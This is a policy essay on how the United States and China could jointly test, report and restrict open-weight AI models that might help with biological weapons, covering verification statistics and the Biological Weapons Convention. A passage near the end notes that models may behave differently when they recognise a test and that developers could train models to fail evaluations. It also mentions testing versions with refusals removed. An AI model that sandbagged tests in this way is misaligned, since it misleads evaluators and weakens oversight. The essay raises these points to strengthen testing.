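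Each side would reveal something about what its tests can and cannot find. The exchange could also turn into prepared speeches if the wrong people attend. MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the failure in Geneva on the US sending technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. They also mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior leaders, to the new talks. A senior politician could authorise a result but probably could not explain how to run a biology trial, so each delegation needs both political officials and technical experts.

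The two governments are likely to agree to exchange testing practices because doing so requires little of them and benefits both. Bessent expected them to do so in November, and a Chinese official has admitted that China needs more professional testing. However, China's public summary of the planned talks didn't mention testing, so it is not certain that China has agreed to this in private.

A shared definition is harder to write than it sounds. "Helps with biological weapons" is too vague, since a good textbook does that. A workable definition would specify at least these things:

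- the tasks on which testers measure the model, using harmless substitutes for dangerous agents;
- the people it helps, such as novices or trained biologists;
- the comparison, preferably what the same kind of people can do with the internet alone;
- the condition of the model, which for open weights should include versions with the refusals removed;
- the size of the improvement that counts as dangerous.

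Scores on written tests would make a poor threshold by themselves. Open-weight models from both countries already outscore experts on several biology tests, so a limit at expert level would rule out models that millions of people can download. Negotiators could set the limit higher, but they would then need evidence that a higher score means more practical danger. Laboratory trials measure practical danger more directly, but they are slow and the published ones are small.

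In the Brookings essays, Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, says the danger depends on how much a model adds to a person's skills, how fast harm can spread, how hard it is to identify the attacker, whether the model connects to fields such as biology, and how weak the surrounding regulation is. A developer can estimate the added skill before publishing a model but not most of the other factors, so a definition for open models has to rely mainly on what the model can do.

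Chan proposes common guidelines that would restrict model outputs about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model in either country. The guidelines would help with closed models, but for open weights they would have to cover what developers publish.

A shared definition would cost each government some freedom to call its own models safe. Either could also sabotage it by insisting on a limit so high that no model reaches it. Experts could probably agree on a draft, since Chan, Qi and their fellow contributor Zheng Lefeng all favour some common safety standards. It is less certain that politicians would adopt it. Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A definition imposes no duty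 by itself, which makes it easier for him to accept but also less useful.

### Parallel duties to test

The United States and China could each pass a law requiring developers to test powerful models for biological danger before publishing the weights. The two laws could share a minimum standard without a treaty. Matt Sheehan calls this kind of approach "parallel" action, in which each government does what it thinks sensible without making its policy depend on the other's.

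Purely parallel action does little to reassure a government that will require its companies to test their models only if it expects the other government to do the same. Coordinating the timing of announcements could help. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that in Lima, Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce that humans would control nuclear weapons, not whether to follow the policy. Washington and Beijing could likewise prepare separate testing rules and announce them on the same day.

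The United States would have to abandon its voluntary approach. The law could require a company to test a model and report the results without letting officials forbid its release, as a licensing system would. But a company could then report a dangerous result and publish the model anyway. Letting officials stop the release would work better against misuse but meet much more resistance.

The US government has been more interventionist in practice than in its policy statements. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that Washington already runs a de facto licensing system, because it has used export controls to decide who can use certain closed models. According to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, the US government also asked OpenAI to give selected partners a preview of GPT-5.6 for evaluation. These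 cases suggest that officials will intervene when a model alarms them. But the cases involved closed models and mostly cyber risks, so they give little reason to expect a general duty for open-weight models soon.

China's existing review of AI content mostly doesn't cover open weights, so MacCarthy is too optimistic about them when he says China could easily adapt that review to safety. Beijing could, however, create a separate duty for open weights. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that the government could already limit open releases, and infers from the lack of limits that officials have not been worried enough to do so.

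Their attitude could change. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) shows that Xi's July speech gave security and control as much prominence as support for open models, though it is often read as a simple endorsement of them. A testing requirement fits both aims. Beijing would accept it more readily if Chinese institutions ran the tests and could keep dangerous details private, but Americans would then have to trust reports they had not produced.

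### A six-month hold, month by month

A delayed release would apply only to models that cross an agreed threshold. The developer would withhold the weights for a fixed period, during which it could offer the model through its own service or to approved partners. The partners' tests might reveal a weakness, and defenders would have time to prepare.

Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous biological capability in month 0. A developer finishes an equally capable open-weight model in month 4, and the agreement requires a six-month hold.

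| Month | Without the hold | With the hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A closed model reaches the capability | The same |
| 4 | An equal model's weights go online | The developer finishes the model but keeps the weights back |
| 10 | People have had copies for six months | The weights go online |

Defenders would have ten months to prepare instead of four if the closed developer told them in month 0. They could spend the extra time on work that doesn't depend on knowing which pathogen an attacker would choose. Hospitals could replenish protective equipment and rehearse how to isolate patients. Public health laboratories could check that they can identify unusual infections, and DNA sellers could update their order checks.

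Governments could also find out how dangerous the capability is. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the laboratory sessions took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended. If officials prepared a similar trial in advance and began recruiting as soon as the closed model appeared, they might have early results by month 7 or 8. That would be too late for a release in month 4 but in time for one in month 10. If the model hardly helped anyone in the trial, the governments could end the hold early.

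Six months is too short for some defences. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. The developers knew exactly which virus they were fighting and had enormous funding. Vaccine makers would have much less information if they were warned only that a model can help with pathogens in general.

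The six-month hold should start when the open-weight developer finishes the model and reports it. If the hold started when the closed model arrived in month 0, it would end in month 6 and delay publication by only two months. If the open-weight model took seven months to catch up, the hold would end before that model existed. A developer might delay its report to suit its schedule, but that would only delay its own release.

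A hold has no benefit once people can get an equally dangerous model. That could happen because an older open model has the same capability, someone steals the weights, or a developer outside the agreement publishes first. In the example, if a French or Emirati developer released an equally capable model in month 5, the benefit would fall from six months to one.

The likely benefit of a hold depends on how many developers outside the agreement could publish an equally capable model. Suppose there is a 10% chance at the start of each month that one of them does. A six-month hold then provides, on average, about 4.2 months in which no equally capable model is public, compared with about 2.1 months if the chance is 30%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a hold makes more sense for huge language models, which few developers can train, than for biological design tools. A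 hold also achieves nothing if nobody uses the time, so an agreement should specify who will prepare what before it requires a company to wait.

If every new model above the threshold had to wait six months before its weights were released, the commercial harm would recur with each release. The best open models with dangerous capabilities would always appear about ten months after their closed rivals, instead of four. Chinese companies would suffer more than American ones, since some lack the chips to make up the loss by selling access during the hold.

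A developer could instead give the weights to a few approved cloud companies, which would run the model and monitor its use. China's draft export catalogue would complicate this, because it treats a transfer to one foreign customer more strictly than publication. China would have to treat such transfers less strictly than publication for this kind of staged release to work internationally.

The US government has accepted staged releases of closed models. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported that it still limited Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users, although it had lifted its controls on the safer Fable 5. Anthropic had earlier set up Project Glasswing so that selected organisations could use Mythos to repair their software. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included none from China, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request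 for access. If the "trusted partners" in a staged release always excluded Chinese defenders, Beijing would have little reason to support an agreement on such releases. Part of this problem can be avoided in biology, because health agencies can prepare for a danger without using the model that creates it.

Beijing has also considered limits. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that the Commerce Ministry discussed them with leading developers and that they could have covered open-weight and unreleased models, though it was unclear whether or when they would take effect. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, in late July, and the October draft favours open releases. Both are evidence against MacCarthy's reading of such reports, which was that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed.

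Therefore, neither government is likely to accept a hold soon. A serious incident or an alarming laboratory result could change that quickly, as Mythos did for cyber risks. Scott Singer told The News International that China "will have to face up to" the fact that some models will become dangerous.

### Checks by hosting sites

MacCarthy's proposal goes further than the Brookings article he published with Schonander on the same day. He wants a neutral technical body to set safety standards covering cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Approved auditors would test models against the standards and certify those that passed. Before hosting foreign open models, cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face would have to ensure that the models had American safety certification. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

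This would give developers a commercial reason to take part. MacCarthy notes that Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and that Perplexity, DoorDash and the coding company Cursor also use Chinese models. Unlike a ban, certification would let such companies keep using the models that passed. MacCarthy argues that without some security guarantee, each country will eventually shut out the other's models. Chinese authorities have already told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing surveillance concerns.

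The certification system should cover domestic models too. If American hosts needed certificates only for foreign models, Beijing could reasonably call the rule a trade barrier, and an attacker could still download an uncertified American model. China would be unlikely to let an American body decide whether its models were safe. Each government could approve its own auditors and accept the other's certificates if both used the same tests, although that would require more trust than either has shown.

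Hosts could check the largest original models and the most popular derivatives, which would cover most downloads, but too many derivatives appear each day to test every upload. They could also refuse versions whose uploaders advertise that the safeguards have been removed. Like a national ban, host checks would reduce casual access more than deliberate misuse, and they work best when done before a model's first download.

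The United States could require such checks without China's agreement, and Washington's growing suspicion of Chinese models makes some version of this plausible. Beijing could easily impose its own checks on sites such as ModelScope. The two governments are more likely to create separate systems than a shared one, but these would still help if both tested for biological danger.

### A joint ban on certain models

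Under a joint ban, both governments would forbid their companies to publish models that crossed a biological red line. Developers could still use such models themselves or offer them to vetted scientists through a monitored service. The ban would need penalties for companies, a way to settle disputes over test results and a plan for models from other countries.

Zheng compares the problem to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which relied on control of materials, national laws and a shared view that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He admits governments can't simply copy that approach for AI, which is cheap to reproduce and mostly commercial. He would avoid broad bans on technology, start with red lines agreed between the United States and China, and promote them to other countries through the United Nations. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the same collection, is more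 pessimistic about control because laboratories and computers are easier to hide than nuclear facilities.

A broad ban would conflict with both countries' support for open models. Qi warns that safety rules should not impose unnecessary barriers on poorer countries, and Beijing would probably make the same argument. The ban could also fail after American and Chinese companies had sacrificed years of releases, if a third country published an equivalent model.

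A narrow ban is more realistic. For example, it could apply to specialised tools trained to design or improve dangerous human viruses, and leave general-purpose language models alone. Both governments already restrict some dangerous biological work, and the Chinese scholar Huang Li has proposed barring models that could help people make weapon components. But specialised tools are cheaper to train than large language models, so the two countries would need others to join early.

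### A lesson from the sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other, sometimes at dangerously close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow five years later. Their navies had largely negotiated it.

The agreement set modest rules. Ships had to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals. They could not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships or shine powerful lights at the other side's navigation bridges. Each country had to give three to five days' warning of activities that would endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and the two sides met every year to review how the rules were working.

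These rules did not limit how many ships either country could build, what weapons the ships carried or where they could sail on the high seas. Each navy could accept the rules because they protected its own sailors without deciding who would win the Cold War. The agreement survived several crises between the governments but did not prevent every confrontation. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute about passage through territorial waters.

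The United States and China have similar but weaker arrangements, including a 1998 agreement on military maritime consultations. Beijing cancelled talks under it in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two sides resumed them in 2024. Talks through an AI channel could be cancelled in the same way.

The naval example supports alerts and regular meetings between specialists, but it gives much less support for limiting open-weight releases. Private companies publish most AI models, so governments do not command releases as they command their navies. A dangerous capability may stay hidden until someone tests for it, unlike an approaching ship, which a captain can see. Nobody can recall published weights, whereas two ships can separate after a near miss. The attackers who worry both governments would also not be parties to the agreement.

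### A minimal agreement in plain words

A short agreement could give the existing promises some content without asking either country to restrict its developers. It might have these four clauses:

1. **Contact.** Each government will name one office to send and receive AI warnings. The office will have staff at all hours who can understand a technical warning, and the two offices will practise together every three months.

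2. **Alerts.** A government will warn the other within three days if it has good reason to believe that:
   - a model whose weights are public, or soon will be, gives people substantially more help with making a dangerous pathogen than they could get from the internet alone;
   - someone has tried to use AI to prepare a biological attack that could affect the other country; or
   - someone has stolen or leaked the weights of a closed model that gives such help.

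The duty applies wherever the developer is based. The warning will identify the model, if known, and the kind of test or evidence, but will leave out dangerous biological details. The recipient will reply within one day and explain within two weeks what it has done.

3. **Testing.** Experts from both countries will meet at least twice a year to compare ways of testing models for biological danger. Within a year they will propose a common definition of "substantially more help".

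4. **Limits.** Neither government will treat a warning as an admission of fault, publish it without permission or use it as the sole reason for sanctions. The agreement does not cover chips or restrict the publication of models. Other governments may join.

The alert clause applies even if no one has been hurt. Until the experts agree on a definition, each government would have to judge what counts as substantially more help. They will sometimes disagree, but an unnecessary warning does much less harm than a missed one.

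A government could abuse the clause by sending alarming claims about every successful foreign model. Open weights offer some protection, because the recipient can download the model and repeat the test. The promise not to publish warnings would also make such claims less useful as propaganda.

Washington may dislike the promise about sanctions, which could look like an amnesty for Chinese companies. The wording leaves Washington free to act on other evidence, but a government that punished a company right after being warned about it would probably get no more warnings. Leaving chips out of the agreement would help protect the technical work from disputes elsewhere. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' concern that new American chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal will test the improved relationship.

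If testers found a danger before the weights went online, the recipient could ask the developer to wait, although the agreement would not oblige it to. If the weights were already public, the recipient could ask hosts to remove them and warn health agencies and DNA sellers. The two offices could rehearse both cases.

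## Checking that both sides comply

If a country promises that its companies won't publish models above a certain threshold, the other country can check by downloading and testing the models they do publish. Promises to test models before release, to report the results honestly or to hold some models back are much harder to check, because the evidence stays inside the company.

| Claim | Can the other country check it? |
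|---|---|
| A published model is below the threshold | Yes, on its own machines and without permission |
| The developer published the same version that it tested | Yes, if the developer registered the file beforehand |
| The developer ran the agreed tests before release | Only with access to the company's records |
| An unpublished model is below the threshold | Only with access to the model |
| The developer has withheld a dangerous model | Partly: outsiders can see that it has not appeared, but not whether it exists or who has copies |

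### Testing a published model

Suppose the two countries agree that no company may publish a model that completes more than 50% of a set of biological tasks that use harmless stand-ins. A Chinese company publishes a model, and American testers want to check whether it breaks the rule. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing institutes, already describes much of the procedure for doing so.

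1. **Confirm the file.** The testers compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. Two laboratories with the same hash have the same model. They should run it themselves, because hosting companies sometimes serve compressed or badly configured copies with noticeably different abilities.

2. **Run the agreed tests.** Before starting, the testers write down which tasks they will use, how long answers may be and how they will mark them. They try out instructions on one group of tasks and keep another group unseen for the final score. If an AI model marks the answers, people re-mark a sample.

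3. **Estimate what a determined user could get.** A model's first score usually understates its ability, because the instructions may suit it badly or it may refuse to answer. The testers therefore try better instructions, more reasoning time and, since these are open weights, a version with the refusals removed. They could go on improving the score for months, so an agreement should fix a budget of money and expert time for this step.

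4. **Compare the result with the threshold.** The testers compare the whole range of plausible scores with the threshold, as well as the single best estimate.

5. **Report.** The report gives the file's hash, the settings, the uncertainty and any ties between the testers and the developer.

The guidance covers only tests that a computer can score. It leaves out the two kinds of test that matter most for biological misuse, trials with human novices and attempts to get past safeguards, so American and Chinese experts would have to write that guidance themselves.

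### How many tasks a verdict needs

Say the model completes 45 of 100 tasks. Another hundred tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score, so 45% is only an estimate of the model's true success rate. Statisticians describe the uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the interval is roughly

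*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 0.45 and *n* at 100, the square root is about 0.05 and the margin is about 10 percentage points. The interval runs from about 35% to 55%, so the test does not show whether the model is above or below the 50% threshold.

The testers need about 1,060 tasks (1.96² × 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.03²) to shrink the margin of error to 3 points. The last column of the table gives the chance that a model whose true rate is 45% gets a confidence interval entirely below 50%.

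| Tasks | Interval around a score of 45% | Chance of a clear pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35–55% | 18% |
| 200 | 38–52% | 31% |
| 400 | 40–50% | 52% |
| 1,060 | 42–48% | 91% |

The four biology tests that Reflection used on open-weight models had between 96 and 200 questions each. That is enough to show that a model far outscores experts, but too few to tell whether a model scoring near a limit is above or below it. Asking the same 100 questions ten times does not help much. It evens out random variation in the model's answers, but those 100 questions may still be unusually easy or hard.

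Testers also need extra tasks for trying out instructions. NAAIMES suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final score, which would mean writing 3,500 to 5,300 in all. But it calls this a rule of thumb and says large test sets can use a smaller share for practice.

Negotiators also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. On 100 tasks, a score of 40 or less puts the whole confidence interval below the threshold, a score of 60 or more puts it above, and anything in between is inconclusive. A company could publish a model with an inconclusive score if testers had to prove a violation, but would have to wait if it had to prove that the model was below the threshold. The stricter rule makes more sense for open weights because nobody can reverse the release, and it gives the developer a reason to pay for a longer test.

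The same caution applies to comparisons between countries. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI Safety Institute, calculates that a score of 83 out of 100 has an uncertainty interval of 74–89%. A rival model that scores 87 may therefore be no better. An American or Chinese official who cites a gap of that size as proof of the other country's carelessness is overstating the evidence.

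### Why honest laboratories disagree

In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean government institutes ran harmless public tests on the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as NAAIMES was then called, reported that Singapore first measured a score of 89.9% on school mathematics problems, while the United States measured 96.4%. After exchanging code and transcripts, the institutes found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

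On a reading test, the British institute measured 73.3%, Singapore 77.5% and the United States 82.7%. Nobody had made an error this time, but the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions.

The British and American institutes each reported a margin of error of less than half a point on the reading test, yet their scores were more than nine points apart. A margin of error accounts for random variation but not differences in method, so a longer test would not have brought the scores together. If an agreement had set a limit of 80%, the American institute would have reported a violation and the other two institutes would not.

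These institutes were on friendly terms and their experts met every week. American and Chinese testers who disagreed in the same way might well suspect each other of cheating, so they should agree beforehand to exchange code and transcripts whenever their scores conflict. If the scores still differ, the higher one should count, provided the other side can reproduce it, because an attacker can use whichever instructions work best.

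Reproducing a biological result may require one side to reveal how it got dangerous help out of the model. The testers could instead demonstrate the method on a harmless task, but this would be less convincing.

The two laboratories can also get different results if they test in different languages. The American institute found that Llama did much better in English than in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The gap between English and Chinese is probably smaller for most leading models, but both laboratories should still test in both languages.

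### Keeping the test questions secret

Testers have two reasons to keep biological test questions secret. Some questions and answers contain information that could help an attacker, and any public question may end up in later models' training data, allowing them to score well from memory. ISED recommends that testers describe how they wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps provide invented examples, without releasing the dangerous material.

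Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* and ISED would both give different readers different amounts of detail. The Forum would publish the research question, for example, but reserve private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses for its most restricted tier. ISED would let trusted government institutes see more than the public does. Its examples are the members of NAAIMES, which does not include China.

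Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American AI safety institutes, although their countries are allies, should share some kinds of information with their partners, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Washington and Beijing are therefore unlikely to exchange detailed questions about pathogens soon.

The United States and China can both test a published model without revealing their test questions to each other. Each can run its own questions on the same model weights and share only the scores. A laboratory can give the other side a hash of its question set before the model comes out, to show that it didn't choose the questions afterwards to get the result it wanted. If a dispute arises, a few experts whom both governments trust could examine the questions and confirm that they match the hash.

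The laboratories could also share a harmless set of questions in full. If they get the same score on the shared set but different scores on their secret sets, the difference probably comes from the questions and not from how they run the model.

### Checking before publication

Checks before publication can prevent a dangerous release, but they depend on access that companies and governments are reluctant to give.

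Companies' promises alone are weak evidence of compliance. Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify whether a developer follows its own safety framework, or whether the framework works. Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its framework. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the voluntary 2024 Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

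A registration rule would make lying riskier. Before releasing a model, the developer would send its own government the model file's hash and the test results. On the day of release, that government would pass both to the other country, whose testers could check that the published file matched the hash and repeat the tests. They could expose a false report within weeks, though by then people would already have the weights.

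Governments could go further by having each country's national institute test its own companies' models before release and send a summary to the other country's institute. Neither country would have to show the other an unreleased model. But Asia Society notes that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, and that China has a similar problem. Lee and Hedlin expect that binding, verifiable agreements will take a long time.

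The American testing scheme would not check whether China complies. In August 2026 the White House told leading American companies that its new testing framework would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. American officials could hardly have tested those models before release without Chinese help, but they can test them afterwards.

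In joint testing before release, officials from both countries would examine the same unpublished model. Only sending it questions would reveal little about how the company built it. If officials could also retrain the model or examine its internal workings, they could measure its abilities more accurately but might be able to copy it. A company about to give its weights away has less to fear from copying than the developer of a closed model. The risk is greater if the model fails the test, because a rival government would have had access to a model too dangerous to publish. Joint testers should therefore work on the developer's premises or through a connection the developer controls.

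Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees while a model is in training. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that current Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory. Either country could adopt Amodei's idea for its own companies, but it is hard to imagine either admitting the other's evaluators.

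### International inspection

The most ambitious proposals borrow from nuclear inspection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an international agency that would check whether each country properly regulates its most advanced AI. Inspectors could visit data centres and compare what they found with reports of how companies used their chips. They could also send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't return a solution in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors could run this test without seeing any of the company's data.

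Countries that failed inspection could not import advanced chips. This would be a strong incentive for many countries but a weak one for China, because the United States already stops it from buying many of these chips. Washington would have to offer China better access in return for compliance, which would bring back the trade of chips for safety that American officials want to avoid.

The inspections would also miss much of what matters for misuse. Belfield starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which no released Chinese model is thought to have reached. Inspectors who found a large training run would learn that a model exists, but not how much it can help with pathogens. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would be much less useful if better algorithms let companies train powerful models with far less computing. He also expects such institutions to take years or decades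 to build.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They concede that many of the best technical methods do not work yet, but argue that physical access to data centres can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with 18 experts, adds that researchers still have little idea how to combine the methods so that one covers another's weaknesses.

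| Approach | Access required | Secrets at risk | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country tests published models | None | Almost none | What a model can do after release |
| National institutes test at home and exchange summaries | Each government's access to its own companies | Few | What each government reports before release |
| Joint testing before release | Foreign officials' access to an unpublished model | Unreleased abilities, methods of testing | What that model can do before release |
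| International inspection | Data centres, chips and usage records | Commercial and possibly military computing | Whether companies are hiding large training runs |

An agreement about publishing models needs less inspection than one about training them, so the two countries could start with registration and tests of published models, and reserve joint testing for the few models that come close to the threshold.

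### Who has tested together so far

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of NAAIMES: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. After the Llama exercise, the network ran two more. For the third, which tested AI agents, UK AISI lists participants from every member except the United States, and none from China.

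Chinese bodies run their own tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes this year's round, highlighting tests of coding models, smartphones and software agents. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has done more testing in biology and has tested American models as well as Chinese ones. American and British institutes have likewise tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, so the two sides already examine each other's models, but separately.

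None of these accounts describes a joint test by Chinese and Western bodies. The closest work is in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, which describes a glossary of AI terms that American and Chinese experts wrote together in 2024 and updated in January 2026. It also describes five meetings since October 2023 at which leading researchers from both countries produced joint technical assessments. Institutes may have worked together without announcing it, so an adviser should be careful about calling a US–China test the first of its kind.

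The two countries could begin by repeating the 2024 exercise with one American and one Chinese open-weight model, using school mathematics as the test subject. This would show whether their laboratories can get the same results before they have to discuss pathogens, and neither side would reveal anything sensitive.

### Breaches that checks miss or catch too late

A model can pass its test and then become more dangerous when someone else fine-tunes it, and popular models have too many derivatives for anyone to run a thousand-task test on each. Developers can account for this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on biology, testing it, and publishing the original only if the copy is still below the threshold. Hosting sites can watch for derivatives advertised as having biological skills and send the most popular ones for testing. If a derivative exceeds the threshold, its maker should be responsible,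 unless the original developer didn't test a fine-tuned copy.

Anonymous uploads are harder to punish. A hash shows whether an uploaded file matches a registered model, but not who uploaded it. Few companies can train a very large original model, so the list of suspects for one is short, but a derivative could come from almost anyone. Hosting sites could refuse large models from unidentified accounts and remove dangerous models quickly. An anonymous upload should lead to an alert and a joint investigation, but it would be poor evidence that a government had broken its commitments.

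Models may also do worse in tests than in ordinary use. NAAIMES warns that a model's behaviour can change when the wording of a question suggests a test, and that testers cannot rule this out just because the model never mentions being tested. China's Framework 3.0 lists models deceiving evaluators as a risk. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail tests it recognises. Testers can disguise their questions as ordinary requests, or fine-tune the model slightly to see whether its score jumps. Once the weights are published, testers can keep trying for years, so a low score should never give a model permanent clearance.

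A government could also evade an agreement by paying a laboratory in a third country to publish a model for it. The agreement should therefore hold a country responsible for models that its government or companies trained or paid for, wherever the weights appear. Violations would be hard to prove, because the best evidence might come from spies whom the accusing government wants to protect. Chip purchases, payments and the movement of staff could support an accusation. Without proof, the accuser could still ask for an explanation, press the third country to join the agreement and withhold trade benefits. These remedies are weak, and a determined government might accept them and evade the agreement anyway.

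In the worst case, testers discover a violation after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Penalties can then only influence what happens next. The developer's government could fine it and require it to let outside testers examine its next model before release. If the government refused to act, the other country could shut the company out of its market or suspend some of the agreement's benefits.

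The penalty should depend on whether the company lied. If it falsified the registered results, both governments have good reason to be severe. If it ran the agreed tests properly and they missed the danger, the experts should change the tests and recheck other models that passed them. Punishing honest mistakes as harshly as fraud would discourage developers from reporting dangers they discover after release, when an early warning would be most useful.

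## Which international body could govern biological AI risks

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind developers in other countries, such as France and the United Arab Emirates. Governments would need a wider body to set rules for those developers and perhaps check compliance. The obvious candidate is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological weapons. The United States and China both belong to it, but it has only a handful of staff, no inspectors and no rules on AI. The existing alternatives each either exclude one of the two countries or have no authority over what companies publish.

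### What the BWC bans and whom it binds

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical draft treaties two years later, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came into force in March 1975. By its fiftieth anniversary it had 188 members, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons 'must not only be unthinkable but also impossible'* (2025). Israel and a few other countries have not joined. The current American administration supports the ban. In *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, Rubio (2025) called it a "fundamental cornerstone" of peace and security.

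Under Article I, members may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also may not have equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from talks in Geneva, explains that the criterion keeps the ban relevant whatever scientists invent and extends it to undiscovered pathogens.

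A government that used AI to design a biological weapon would therefore already be breaking the treaty. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council for agreements banning the use of AI to develop such weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). A new ban would add little for states, but it would add more if it covered the models that developers release.

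The BWC binds states, not terrorists or companies. Article IV requires each member to take any necessary measures to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory or under its control. Members usually do this through criminal law.

### Whether the treaty could reach a published model

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention fits model weights poorly, because they are neither a pathogen nor a device for spreading one. A general-purpose model also has many peaceful uses, and a limit on quantities makes no sense for a file that anyone can copy. Article I would more easily cover a tool trained to make human viruses deadlier, with no plausible medical use, because training it could count as part of developing a weapon.

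Article IV offers a better argument. Suppose a government's own testers find that a model gives novices substantial help with growing a dangerous virus, and the government lets the developer publish the weights anyway. Other members could say that it had failed to take a necessary preventive measure. But the duty covers weapons development within a country's territory or under its control, and most people who download the weights live elsewhere. Each member also decides for itself which measures are necessary.

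Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention bars members from transferring banned agents or weapons to anyone, or helping other states to make them. Its ban on assistance does not mention terrorist groups. The Security Council partly filled that gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire biological weapons, and also to control related technology. That technology includes items on a country's own control list, so the United States or China could arguably bring dangerous models under the resolution by listing them. Other countries would not have to list the same models.

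By contrast, *BWC Article X* (2025) describes Article X as a duty to ensure the broadest accessibility of biology for peaceful purposes, and notes that each member interprets it for itself. Some developing countries have complained for decades that export controls deny them biological technology. If Washington and Beijing withheld biological models, those countries could call it another denial.

Members could settle the matter without amending the treaty. About every five years they hold a Review Conference, where they can adopt a shared interpretation by consensus, meaning that any one member can block it. In 1996 they used this method to confirm that the treaty effectively bans the use of biological weapons, although Article I does not mention use. At the next conference, in 2027, they could agree that Article IV requires governments to have powerful models tested for biological danger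 before publication.

### Why the BWC has no verification

The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In the 1990s, members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the talks ended. American officials argued that inspectors would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. Their doubt about catching cheats was reasonable, because a vaccine factory and a weapons programme can use much of the same equipment.

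Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to send each other annual declarations about their laboratories, but many do not. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia have vetoes. Even so, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread.

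In 2022 the members created a working group to strengthen the treaty in seven areas, including verification, national laws and scientific advice. The group works by consensus and had 60 days of negotiation over four years. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on about 93.5% of the draft report. The rest contains some of the hardest disputes, and members can abandon everything they have accepted if the whole report fails. The final session is due on 7–11 December. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on transfers of biological technology as deeply contested.

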